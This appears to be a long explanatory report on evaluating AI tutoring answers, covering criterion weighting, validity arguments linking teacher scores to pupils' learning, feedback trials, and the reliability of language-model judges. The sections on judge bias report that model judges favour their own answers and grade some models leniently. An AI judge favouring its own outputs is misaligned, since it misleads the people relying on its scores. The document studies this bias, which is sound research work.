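2 × w_accuracy − w_expressiveness − ½ × w_usefulness − ½ × w_fit

If accuracy has at least as much weight as each of the other criteria, this can't be negative, so model B leads or ties. Three teachers who disagree about the exact weights might easily agree on that condition, which is enough to settle the ranking.

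Finally, multi-criteria decision methods offer a systematic way to choose weights. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, experts compare criteria two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). The method turns these comparisons into weights and checks their consistency. For example, someone who ranks accuracy above clarity and clarity above style shouldn't rank style above accuracy. Suppose the physics teachers rate accuracy at 3 against each of the other three criteria and rate those three as equal. Accuracy then gets half of the weight and the others get a sixth each, which produces the scores of 3.83 and 4.50 in the table.

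Jović, Domazet and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated AHP–Fuzzy AHP Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*, used this method with eight experts, who judged five models' lectures on three software engineering topics. Accuracy received a weight of 0.405. Depth, examples and clarity received 0.1735 each, and presentation and language style shared the rest. A "fuzzy" version, which replaces each comparison with a range to allow for uncertainty, lowered the weight for accuracy to about 0.32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on all three topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on two and fifth on the other, so a ranking from a single topic would have misrepresented it, whatever the weights.

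The researchers also varied the leading weights by 10% to 20%, and the ranking hardly changed, but this tests only a narrow range. For the physics models, a 40% weight on accuracy would vary only between 32% and 48%. Model B would lead throughout that range, so the test would not show that the order reverses when the weight falls below 25%.

The method also still lets high marks on some criteria offset low marks on others, because the final score is a weighted sum. With Jović and colleagues' weights, a lecture with mostly incorrect content and top marks for everything else would score 0.335, while one with minor inaccuracies and the second-best mark for everything else would score 0.266. Setting a minimum mark for accuracy would reject the mostly incorrect lecture under any weights.

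## Do teachers' scores match what learners prefer and what they learn?

An overall index summarizes teachers' opinions, however it is weighted. Suppose three physics teachers give a model's answers an average of 4.5 out of 5, and a school buys the model because it expects its pupils to learn more. The school may be right, but the teachers didn't measure learning. The school's conclusion depends on several assumptions about what the score means, and each needs its own evidence.

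### From a score to a claim about learning

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed a way to decide what evidence to collect. Researchers first write down the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, which Kane calls the interpretive argument. They then examine whether each step is plausible, and the case they build is the validity argument. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, discusses four kinds of step: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Applied to the school's reasoning, they look like this:

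| Step | What has to be true | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | The 4.5 reflects the rubric, not the answers' style or the teachers' mood | Answers with known mistakes, comparison with reference scores, hidden authorship |
| Generalisation | Other qualified teachers, grading other questions of the same kind, would give about the same score | Several teachers and many questions, with an estimate of how much the score varies between them |
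| Extrapolation | Answers with higher scores help real 14-year-olds to understand more | Learners' own ratings and, better, tests of learners who have read different answers |
| Decision | Pupils will learn more with this model than with whatever they would use otherwise | A randomised trial against that alternative, with its costs and side effects |

A strong step in the argument can't make up for a weak one. Perfect agreement among the three teachers would support generalising their scores to other teachers, but pupils might still learn nothing from the answers they liked.

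Kane advises researchers to start with the assumptions that look most doubtful, because they otherwise tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. Reliability gets more attention than validity partly because researchers can calculate it from the scores alone. In a grading study, the doubtful assumption is usually extrapolation, because testing it requires pupils.

The four steps can be divided further. *Handout for Courtney Bell's Keynote* (Bell, 2012) lists 18 assumptions that link an observer's score for a school lesson to better results for pupils. *An Argument Approach to Observation Protocol Validity* (Bell, Gitomer and colleagues, 2012) develops the approach with data from 82 algebra classrooms. One easily overlooked assumption in Bell's handout is that the test of learning can detect differences in teaching.

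In the falling-balls example, if a test asks only which ball lands first, pupils who read Answer A will do as well as those who read Answer B, since both answers say that the balls land together. A test that asks which ball the Earth pulls on harder would separate the two groups. A researcher who used only the first question might wrongly conclude that the teachers' scores are unrelated to learning.

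### Teachers and students on the same feedback

Asking learners what they think takes less work than testing them. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, a study by researchers at Tohoku University and elsewhere, collected 20,255 essay drafts from 1,899 students on a university English course. Three systems built on GPT-4o highlighted language errors in the drafts and generated comments on how to address them. Students could click "like" or "dislike" on each comment. Four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience of teaching English as a foreign language, rated 581 of the comments on ten criteria, including overall quality.

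Teachers gave the comments that students liked an average of 4.12 for overall quality and the ones students disliked 3.83, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625). The researchers also found no significant relationship between students' votes and the teachers' yes/no judgements, such as whether a comment was factually correct. They conclude that teachers and students were judging fundamentally different things.

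That may be so, but there are too few data to establish it. Almost half of the students never opened the feedback, and those who did voted on only about 3% of the comments they viewed. Of nearly 600 votes, 45 were dislikes. Suppose the teachers rated all 45 disliked comments and 200 liked ones, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1 point. The mean scores of liked and disliked comments would then have had to differ by about 0.32 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The observed difference was 0.29 points, in the direction expected if teachers and students partly agreed.

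The voters were also unusual. Only 259 students voted, most of them once, while ten frequent voters cast a median of 18.5 votes each.

The teachers' scores had problems of their own. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.45 for overall quality, 0.30 for relevance and 0.04 for whether the student would understand the comment. Random error in either set of scores hides a real relationship between them:

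observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the teachers' scores × reliability of the students' votes)

If the true correlation between teachers' scores and learners' votes is 0.6, but the scores have a reliability of 0.45 and the votes 0.3, the observed correlation will be only about 0.22. So researchers need to know how consistently each group judges before concluding that the two groups value different things.

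Teachers agreed least about whether the weakest students would understand a comment. Alpha was 0.39 for comments to upper-intermediate students, 0.17 for intermediate ones and −0.18 for elementary ones. Nearly all the comments passed this criterion, which makes alpha unstable, and there were few elementary students. But teachers could plausibly find it hardest to predict what beginners can follow, so it seems especially worthwhile to ask those learners themselves.

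Teachers' and students' ratings appear to agree more when compared by system than by individual comment. One of the three systems filled in ready-made templates, which rarely explained why something was wrong. In the balanced sample of comments, teachers gave it 3.14 for overall quality, against 4.51 and 4.36 for the two systems whose comments a language model wrote. Students also liked it least, but the gap was small, with 90.0% likes against 95.2% and 93.1%. The gap in students' ratings could be due to chance. If it is real, students shared the teachers' preference but much less strongly, perhaps because a student who doesn't know the rule can't easily tell that the explanation is missing.

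Language models can't yet predict learners' opinions well enough to replace asking them. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had models predict how 321 Japanese high-school pupils rated feedback on their answers to biology questions. Without examples of a pupil's earlier ratings, many models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.1 with that pupil's real ratings. Giving the models six examples helped, and the best correlation was 0.479. Models predicted the group's average ratings better, with a correlation of 0.638 for GPT-5, but they tended to overrate feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols. A physicist might also overrate an explanation such as "a = F/m = mg/m = g".

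### Playing the student and watching the tutor

In Google's learning arena, people who took part in the conversations ranked the models differently from people who read them afterwards. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, 189 educators played students in realistic scenarios. Each talked to two models in turn, without knowing which models they were, and said in which conversation they had been better able to reach their learning goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first place. When 206 educators and other experts read the same conversations and said which tutor had better helped the student reach the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone came first.

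Google's explanation is that what students find helpful at the time often differs from good teaching. One educator wrote that a lazy student would have loved ChatGPT-4o's help, but that it was "not good at all" from a tutor's point of view. Reviewers complained that Gemini's rivals tended to give solutions directly, whereas Gemini made the student do more of the work.

This is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. Before stating a preference, the experts had scored the conversations on a 25-item rubric of good teaching, which included active learning and managing the student's mental load. Using the rubric may have influenced what they counted as help. The people playing students had been busy following a conversation plan. A reader can also compare two finished transcripts more calmly than someone who has just taken part in both conversations.

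The "students" in the arena were experienced teachers playing the part. A teacher who pretends not to understand fractions can guess what would annoy a pupil, but can't report whether an explanation cleared up a confusion the teacher doesn't have. The arena therefore compares two kinds of expert judgement, one of them made while playing a pupil.

Google ran the arena and made the winning model, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. These facts cast more doubt on the ranking than on the finding that the experts and the people playing students gave different results. The arena didn't test learning, so we can't tell from it whose judgments were the better guide. Choosing a tutor by pupils' preferences might favour one that does their homework, or the experts might have favoured a teaching style regardless of whether it helps pupils learn.

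### Useful feedback that doesn't last

Several randomised trials have measured both what learners thought of a model's feedback and how well they did afterwards. The ratings came from the learners, so the trials don't test whether teachers' scores predict learning. They do show that learners can think well of feedback without getting a lasting benefit from it.

In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), 459 Grade 10 pupils wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. One group revised the essay with feedback from GPT-3.5, and the other received only a general instruction to revise. Everyone then wrote an essay on a new topic. Chen and colleagues summarise the results in their paper on feedback for Python students. Pupils rated the feedback as far more useful than the instruction, with a difference of 1.19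 standard deviations. The feedback improved their revisions by 0.19 standard deviations. On the new essay, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

The large difference in ratings isn't surprising, because almost any feedback on an essay looks useful next to "please revise". The pupils weren't necessarily wrong to rate the feedback higher, since it did help them improve their essays, but that doesn't mean they could write a better essay the following week.

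The reported p-value of 0.259 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.36, so the trial is compatible with no lasting benefit and with a worthwhile one. The non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the pupils learned nothing.

Chen and colleagues also summarise a trial by Kinder and colleagues with 269 trainee teachers in Germany. The trainees judged a fictional teacher's decision about a pupil and gave their reasons. One group then received GPT-4's feedback on their answers, and the other received a fixed text in which an expert gave the correct decision and several ways to justify it. In a third trial, by Pankiewicz and Baker, some of the 248 programming students received GPT-4o's explanations of compiler errors, the messages that appear when a program can't run, and the rest didn't. They all took a final test without the explanations, two months after a first test.

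| Trial | Learners' opinion of the model's feedback | Later task without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meyer and colleagues | Far more useful than an instruction to revise (d = 1.19) | No significant difference on a new essay (d = 0.13) |
| Kinder and colleagues | More useful and more interesting than an expert's fixed text | Slightly better justifications on a new case, but no significant difference in correct decisions |
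| Pankiewicz and Baker | 81% found it very or extremely useful | Finished faster (27 minutes against 33), but no significant difference in scores |

Kinder and colleagues' trial is the most encouraging of the three, because the feedback that learners preferred also led to better reasoning on a new case. The effect was small, explaining about 1.7% of the differences in justification quality (f² = 0.017). The same trainees also wrote considerably longer answers, which have more room for good reasons. The feedback may therefore have taught them to write more rather than to reason better.

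In Pankiewicz and Baker's trial, only the students who received the model's explanations rated them, so there are no ratings from the other group for comparison. The explanations were popular, and the students who received them also had a lasting benefit in speed that test scores alone would not have shown.

Help can also raise performance only while students have it. In another trial that Chen and colleagues describe, Zhou and colleagues gave 129 programming students GPT-4's feedback on the first half of each module and removed it for the second. With the feedback, these students scored higher and were less likely to get stuck than a comparison group. Almost all of this advantage disappeared once the feedback stopped.

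None of these trials can show how closely ratings and learning are related, because each compares only two groups of learners and so provides at most two average ratings and two average outcomes. To assess that relationship, researchers need many explanations with different scores, and a measure of what learners gained from each.

### Tutors' approval and pupils' results

A trial in British schools comes closer, because qualified teachers judged every message and the pupils' later answers were recorded. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi, describes the seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When pupils in one group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform always gave them a pre-written hint about their mistake. When pupils in the other group did so, it chose at random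 between a chat with a human tutor and a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages.

Seventeen tutors supervised LearnLM. They revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own, a standard that amounts to a pass mark. They left 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% if we include drafts in which they edited only one or two characters, usually to change an emoji. A later review of the edited drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

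| Pupils who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| On any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| On the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The apparent benefit of tutoring differs greatly across the three rows. Pupils with a human tutor were 25.8 percentage points ahead of those with a hint on a second try at the same question, but only 4.5 points ahead on the next unit, which had a new topic. A study that tested pupils immediately on the question they had just discussed would greatly overstate what they could use later.

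LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next unit (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), and the team estimates a 93.6% probability that the advantage is real. The result is promising, but it comes from five schools and two organisations with an interest in the outcome. Google has since moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into newer models.

Tutors approved a high share of the drafts and pupils got good results, but the main findings don't compare approval with what individual pupils learned. That comparison would be difficult anyway, because pupils never saw the drafts that tutors rejected, so nobody knows what they would have learned from them. A grading study would have the same problem if it tested pupils only on answers that scored 4 or 5. Comparing chats with many edits to chats with few wouldn't solve it, because tutors probably intervened more when a pupil was struggling or losing patience.

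Tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts because of pacing (44.3% of edits). LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain their reasoning, and tutors cut this short when pupils became frustrated. These edits may have rescued conversations that were about to fail, but they may also have removed questions that would have helped pupils on the next topic. The trial could have shown which was true if the platform had randomly sent some pupils the original draft and others the edited one.

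The pupils' own opinions add little evidence, since only 27 answered the survey at the end. Those with tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5 on average, and those with hints rated them 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Trained observers and a year of lessons

No published study seems to have compared teachers' scores for a model's answers with what pupils learned from those answers. The closest evidence concerns human teachers. Starting in 2009, the Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, filmed lessons in six American school districts and had trained observers score them against rubrics. According to the project's 2012 policy brief, *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, about 900 observers scored 7,491 videos of 1,333 teachers. More than three-quarters of the observers had taught for at least six years.

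Few grading studies prepare their graders as thoroughly as these observers were prepared. They trained for 17 to 25 hours, depending on the rubric, and then had to match experts' scores on a set of test videos, which about 23% failed to do. Those who passed took a shorter test at the start of every shift, and on average about 10% failed it and could not score that day.

Even so, a single score was a poor guide to a teacher's usual practice. Consistent differences between teachers accounted for only 14% to 37% of the variation in scores, depending on the rubric. The same teacher did better in some lessons than in others, and observers often disagreed about the same lesson. Differences in how strict observers were overall made up only a small part of the problem. With the most reliable rubric, the Framework for Teaching, reliability rose from 0.37 for one lesson to 0.67 for the average of four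 lessons, each scored by a different observer.

Guarino and Stacy (2012) calculate in *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* that a teacher who is better than about 84% of colleagues has a 22% chance of scoring below average if the score's reliability is 0.37, and an 8% chance if it is 0.67.

A model's score on one question, like a teacher's score on one lesson, is weak evidence of its usual performance, no matter how many teachers grade the answer.

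The project then compared observers' scores with pupils' progress. To measure progress, it predicted each pupil's test result from earlier results and background, then calculated how much better or worse each teacher's pupils did than predicted. The scores and the progress measure came from different classes taught by the same teacher, so one especially able class couldn't raise both.

Teachers with higher scores had pupils who made more progress, on all five rubrics. The relationship was weak. Guarino and Stacy report correlations of 0.12 to 0.34 in mathematics and 0.09 to 0.12 in English, after a correction for random error. If the two measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation r means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen teachers is also the one whose pupils progress more with a probability of

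1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This works out to 54% to 61% for mathematics and 53% to 54% for English, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The choice of test again mattered. In English, observers' scores were clearly more closely related to progress on a reading test that required written answers than to progress on the states' own tests, which were often multiple-choice.

Pupils' opinions added useful information to observers' scores. In mathematics, pupils whose teachers were in the top quarter on the Framework for Teaching made about 2.6 months' more progress than pupils whose teachers were in the bottom quarter. When the project ranked teachers on a combination of those scores and a confidential survey of their pupils, the gap grew to 4.8 months. A pupil who has spent a year in a class knows things that an observer can't see in a few videos. The larger gap is some evidence against dismissing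 what learners say, though a quick "like" is a much poorer source than a careful survey.

Even this weak relationship may be overstated, because schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random, and an orderly, able class can make a teacher look good. The project randomly assigned classes to teachers in its second year, and Rachel Garrett and Matthew Steinberg later used this to study the Framework for Teaching. According to the Shanker Institute's *Student Sorting And Teacher Classroom Observations*, they found that the link between scores and achievement came largely from how pupils were sorted between teachers.

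Guarino and Stacy question whether test gains should be the standard at all, because observers may notice good teaching that the tests don't measure. If so, the scores deserve more credit. A lesson that makes pupils curious about physics, for example, may not raise this year's marks. This is a fair point about lessons, and it applies to an answer's expressiveness too. But it doesn't support the school's reasoning, because the school specifically expects its pupils to learn more.

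These findings may not fully carry over to grading a model's answers. The graders are similar, since both studies ask experienced teachers to judge teaching against written criteria, but the material they judge is very different. An observer sees a small sample of a year's teaching, while a grader can read a whole answer and check every claim in it. That should make the grader's job easier, and a false explanation like Answer A's could well measurably lower a pupil's score on a test about the same topic. But a single paragraph has little influence on what a pupil knows by the end of the year, and answers from two good models may differ less than two teachers do.

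Trained observers with careful rubrics found only a weak relationship, with figures of 0.12 to 0.34. That is a reason not to assume a strong relationship for model answers, although the figures don't estimate how strong it would be. Grading more answers would make a model's average score more precise, but not a better measure of learning.

### Testing the link directly

Fair tests are easier to run on answers than on teachers because researchers can randomly assign answers to pupils. For the physics study, they could collect 60 explanations of why the balls land together, ranging from excellent to poor, and have teachers score them all. Thirty pupils would read each explanation and take a test a week later on the reason and on new cases. The researchers would then correlate each explanation's teacher score with its readers' average test result.

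Such a study has to be large. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the teachers' averaged scores have a reliability of 0.8, and the explanations' effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where pupils' test results have a standard deviation of 1. If 30 pupils read each explanation, their average results have a reliability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 1/30), or about 0.55. Random error then lowers the expected correlation to 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.55), or about 0.33. With 60 explanations, a correlation above about 0.25 is statistically significant, so the study would probably find the link. With 30 explanations, the threshold rises to about 0.36, and the study would probably miss the link.

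Sixty explanations with 30 readers each would take 1,800 pupils, far more than took part in the Eedi trial. Measuring what each pupil understood beforehand would reduce the number needed. It would be wrong to leave pupils with a false explanation, so everyone would need a correct one after the test. An online platform that already gives pupils pre-written hints could do much of this in ordinary lessons if teachers scored several versions of each hint and the platform showed each pupil one at random.

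## Can a language model take over the grading?

Teachers can grade a few hundred answers for a study, but rarely tens of thousands. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Usually, teachers and the judge first grade the same sample of answers with the same rubric. If the two sets of scores are close enough, the judge grades the rest.

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade nine models on the work of English-language teachers, such as planning lessons and giving feedback. Each model did 1,000 tasks three times, for a total of 27,000 responses. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed or failed each response on one criterion at a time, using an expert's reference answer for comparison. On 326 criteria that people in language education had also judged, it agreed with their majority verdict 92.3% of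 the time (a kappa of 0.746).

### What to compare

One overall figure for agreement can hide a serious problem. Suppose the physics teachers and a judge have both graded 100 answers from each model:

| | Teachers' average | Judge's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The judge's scores are 0.3 points too high on average, but subtracting 0.3 from all of them would still leave model A ahead. The judge's scores for single answers could also correlate well with the teachers' scores, because the judge might order each model's answers much as the teachers do. Researchers have to compare the two sets of scores separately for each model to see that the judge overrates model A. They also need to compare the scores on each criterion, since a judge that grades one criterion well can still be very poor at grading another.

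A language-model judge can rank models correctly even if its average score is too high or too low. *REAT* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, had two model judges and a group of human experts compare a new tutoring method with a simpler one. The two judges and the experts used different parts of the scale, so the study compares only the gains in score, and all three sets of scores favoured the new method. This agreement is enough to choose between two versions of a tutor, but not to decide whether an answer deserves a 4.

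Language models can differ a great deal in how severely they grade. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had three models score 12 school science units from 0 to 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 2.96, GPT-4o 2.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 2.18. Two experts accepted 87% of Gemini's scores and 37% of Claude's, although they accepted 82% of Claude's reasoning. But the experts saw the models' scores before giving their own opinions, and the researchers had deliberately chosen excellent units. A model that gave every unit a 3 would have done well, so the study can't show whether Gemini would give a poor unit a low score.

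A language model that agrees with an expert when grading one model's answers may not agree when grading another's. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 responses from several models and conditions. An expert scored 50 of them without seeing Claude's scores, and the kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.786. All 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's own responses under one condition, so the result is little evidence of how fairly it scored the others, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

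### How much agreement is enough?

The natural standard for a language-model judge is how well teachers agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82. The language-model judge's kappa was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, and when it erred, it usually graded too leniently. A judge that reached 0.82 with both reviewers could replace either one without lowering agreement.

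A judge can agree with teachers more closely than they agree with each other, although *BLUEX v2* calls the reviewers' agreement a practical ceiling. Suppose one teacher's scores have a reliability of 0.5. Two such teachers' scores would correlate at about 0.5, because both contain random errors. A judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate with either teacher at √0.5, or about 0.71, because only the teacher's scores would contain errors. The average of three such teachers' scores has a reliability of 0.75, so the perfect judge would correlate with it at √0.75, or about 0.87.

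This can easily make a judge look better than it is. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with the three teachers' average seems to beat the teachers, who correlate at 0.5 with each other. But a fourth teacher would also correlate with that average at about 0.61 (√(0.5 × 0.75)), so the judge is only about as good as one more teacher. A fair test leaves out one teacher at a time and compares both that teacher's scores and the judge's with the average of the rest.

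In *L2-Bench*, the human graders agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.362, about half of the judge's 0.746. Edgell and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't comparable, because the judge was compared with a majority vote, which removes much of the individual graders' error. The human graders' percentage agreement was 89.8%, close to the judge's 92.3%. The wider panel included publishers' staff, academics and some learners as well as teachers.

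### Some criteria are harder for a judge

In the studies that report results by criterion, model judges tend to be better at grading tone and clarity than at grading whether an answer would help the learner. Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 1,050 hints for students partway through a logic proof. Two experts and a model judge scored about a fifth of the hints from 1 to 4.

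| Criterion | Experts' average | Judge's average | Kappa between experts | Kappa between experts and judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fits the rules and the student's proof so far | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Clear | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Gives a reason for the step | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Explains how the step helps later (subgoals) | 1.66 | 2.47 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

The judge's average score for clarity is close to the experts', but the kappa of 0.56 means they often disagreed about which hints were clear. On subgoals, the judge's scores were 0.81 points too high on average and had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.08). Subtracting 0.81 from each score would therefore correct the average but wouldn't help anyone find the good hints.

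Chen and colleagues compared their three human raters with OpenAI's o1 as a judge of feedback on Python exercises. Two humans gave the same score about 80% of the time, while o1 and a human did so about 70%. On whether the feedback identified the student's mistake, kappa was 0.44 to 0.46 between humans and 0.14 to 0.28 between o1 and a human. The gap was smaller on whether the feedback concealed the answer (0.67 to 0.75 between humans, 0.53 to 0.63 between o1 and a human). The humans had practised together for three rounds, while o1 had only the written rubric, so practice may explain some of the difference. Putting a few agreed scores into the judge's prompt would be an easy way to test this.

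In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, experienced mathematics tutors rated 40 replies to pupils' mistakes, with six tutors rating each reply. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 for overall quality, 0.79 for how caring a reply was, 0.54 for usefulness and 0.53 for how human it sounded. The tutors' averages were less reliable on sounding human (0.58 to 0.64) than on usefulness or caring, which may partly explain the low correlation for sounding human. Reliability can't explain the low correlation for usefulness, because the tutors were as reliable on usefulness (0.82) as on caring (about 0.80). With only 40 replies, though, some of the gap between the correlations for usefulness and caring could be chance.

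When people disagree about a criterion, language-model judges may be unreliable on it too. In *Large Language Models as Evaluators in Education* (2025), people disagreed most about whether feedback diagnosed a pupil's error and whether it was encouraging, and the judges, all older models, were also inconsistent on those criteria. But a judge can also fail where people agree, as the one in the logic study did on subgoals, about which the experts agreed well.

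### The right direction but the wrong size

*ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested five versions of a programming tutor, most of which ask students questions about a line of Java instead of explaining it. Three teaching assistants and a model judge, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 200 replies on five criteria. The judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the assistants' scores. On three of the criteria, the assistants' averages were 4.8 or 4.9 out of 5, so there was little variation for the judge to match.

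The assistants' scores averaged 0.27 points higher than the judge's, mostly because of the version that couldn't see the student's work, which scored 3.92 with the assistants and 2.82 with the judge. Both sets of scores indicate that seeing the student's work makes replies better. But the main version led the version without it by 1.70 points in the judge's scores and 0.74 in the assistants', so a study that relied on the judge alone would have reported an effect more than twice as large.

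The judge and the assistants both received replies labelled with the version that wrote them. The judge may have marked the version down because of its label, or the assistants may have been too lenient. Gai and colleagues could have tested the first explanation by running the judge again without the labels.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Chen and colleagues had o1 score feedback written by itself and by teaching assistants. It scored its own feedback higher than the human raters did and the assistants' feedback lower. The human raters also scored o1's feedback higher on average, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.91, but o1 overstated its lead. The human raters gave the best assistant's feedback 9.63 and another's 7.03, while o1 rated the two about equal.

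Newer judges have the same problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

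Every judge ranks the same answers, so this measure of self-preference does not reflect how well a model writes. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 in the worst case. The average was 1.26 without a rubric. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding the names would not fix it.

Scores and rankings can give opposite impressions of this bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably graded every answer strictly, but its own less strictly.

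One explanation, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier research, is that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar data write similar text, so a judge from another company may still favour a model's answer over a teacher's. Ansari and colleagues' measure can't detect this shared preference because it compares judges only with one another. They also checked judges against doctors' opinions, but that check was unfinished. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with people and found that most of the judges it tested favoured related models more than people did, even after it adjusted for how unrelated judges behaved.

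Language-model judges don't always favour their own model family. For feedback on stories, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges from two families slightly favoured their own (by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points), while a third was harder on its own (by 2.8). *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern among leading models. Because the bias varies with the judge and the task, researchers need to measure it in their own study or choose a judge unrelated to the models they are testing.

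### What a judge adds

The best argument for using a language model as a judge is that it can grade many more answers than teachers can. If 1% of a model's answers contain a dangerous mistake, teachers who grade 100 answers have a 37% chance of seeing none (0.99¹⁰⁰). A judge that grades 10,000 answers and detects 80% of the mistakes will find about 80 of the 100.

Judges are also cheap, and they don't tire. They can be very consistent, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges' highly repeatable scores correlated only weakly with people's. Agreement between different judges is better evidence of accuracy, but not proof. In *TutorCaseBench*, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked 11 tutors almost identically (correlations of 0.96 to 0.97), but they could all share a bias, such as one toward long replies. The judges in the medical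 study ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher for each doubling of its length, whereas Shin and colleagues' experts tended to score longer tutoring replies lower.

A judge chosen for its agreement with teachers can also repeat their mistakes. If all three physics teachers miss the false claim in Answer A, researchers will reject a judge that catches it and keep one that doesn't. Experts' reference answers don't settle every case either. In *L2-Bench*, human graders passed those answers on only 80.9% of the criteria, when the figure should have been close to 100%. Either the graders or the reference answers were often wrong, and agreement figures can't show which.

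Researchers can correct a judge's average if teachers have graded a random sample of each model's answers:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (teachers' score − judge's score) on the sample

This removes the judge's bias relative to the teachers, but it saves work only if the judge's scores correlate strongly with theirs. Suppose teachers grade 100 of a model's 2,000 answers, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The teachers' scores alone give an average with a standard error of 0.10. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the teachers', the correction reduces the standard error to about 0.07. Without the judge, teachers would have to grade about 200 answers to achieve that. With a correlation of 0.57, as in *ExplainRoute*, the standard error is still about 0.09, so the judge adds very little. Giving its scores less weight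 would help somewhat.

### Who should grade what

The evidence supports having a language model grade the criteria that researchers can turn into yes/no questions with a reference answer, as in *L2-Bench*. For the physics study, these would be the questions about technical accuracy, such as whether the answer says that the Earth pulls harder on the heavy ball. A physicist should check a random sample of the answers that the model passes and all the answers that it fails, because some of the failed answers will use a good argument that the reference lacks. Adding answers with known mistakes would show how many of those mistakes the model misses, even if the teachers miss them too.

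Teachers should keep grading usefulness, since language-model judges have been weakest at assessing whether an explanation helps the learner. Teachers should also keep grading learner fit until someone shows that a language-model judge can predict what a particular class will understand. A language-model judge could do most of the grading for expressiveness if its scores matched the teachers' on a sample of answers from each model being graded.

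Several language-model judges can help decide which answers teachers see. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) accepts a score only if its three judges are within one point of each other. A grading study could do the same and send the other answers to teachers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes judges that flag a response only if every repeated run fails it, in an educational product already in use. This reduces false alarms but can miss real failures, so the team also tested its more lenient rubrics on a set of severe cases.

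Most of the judges that researchers have compared with teachers are old models, and newer ones may grade usefulness more accurately. No published study seems to have compared the newest judges with teachers on each criterion. A school or company that wants to use one can run that comparison itself with about 100 answers from each model being graded, and should repeat it whenever the judge, the rubric or the graded models change.
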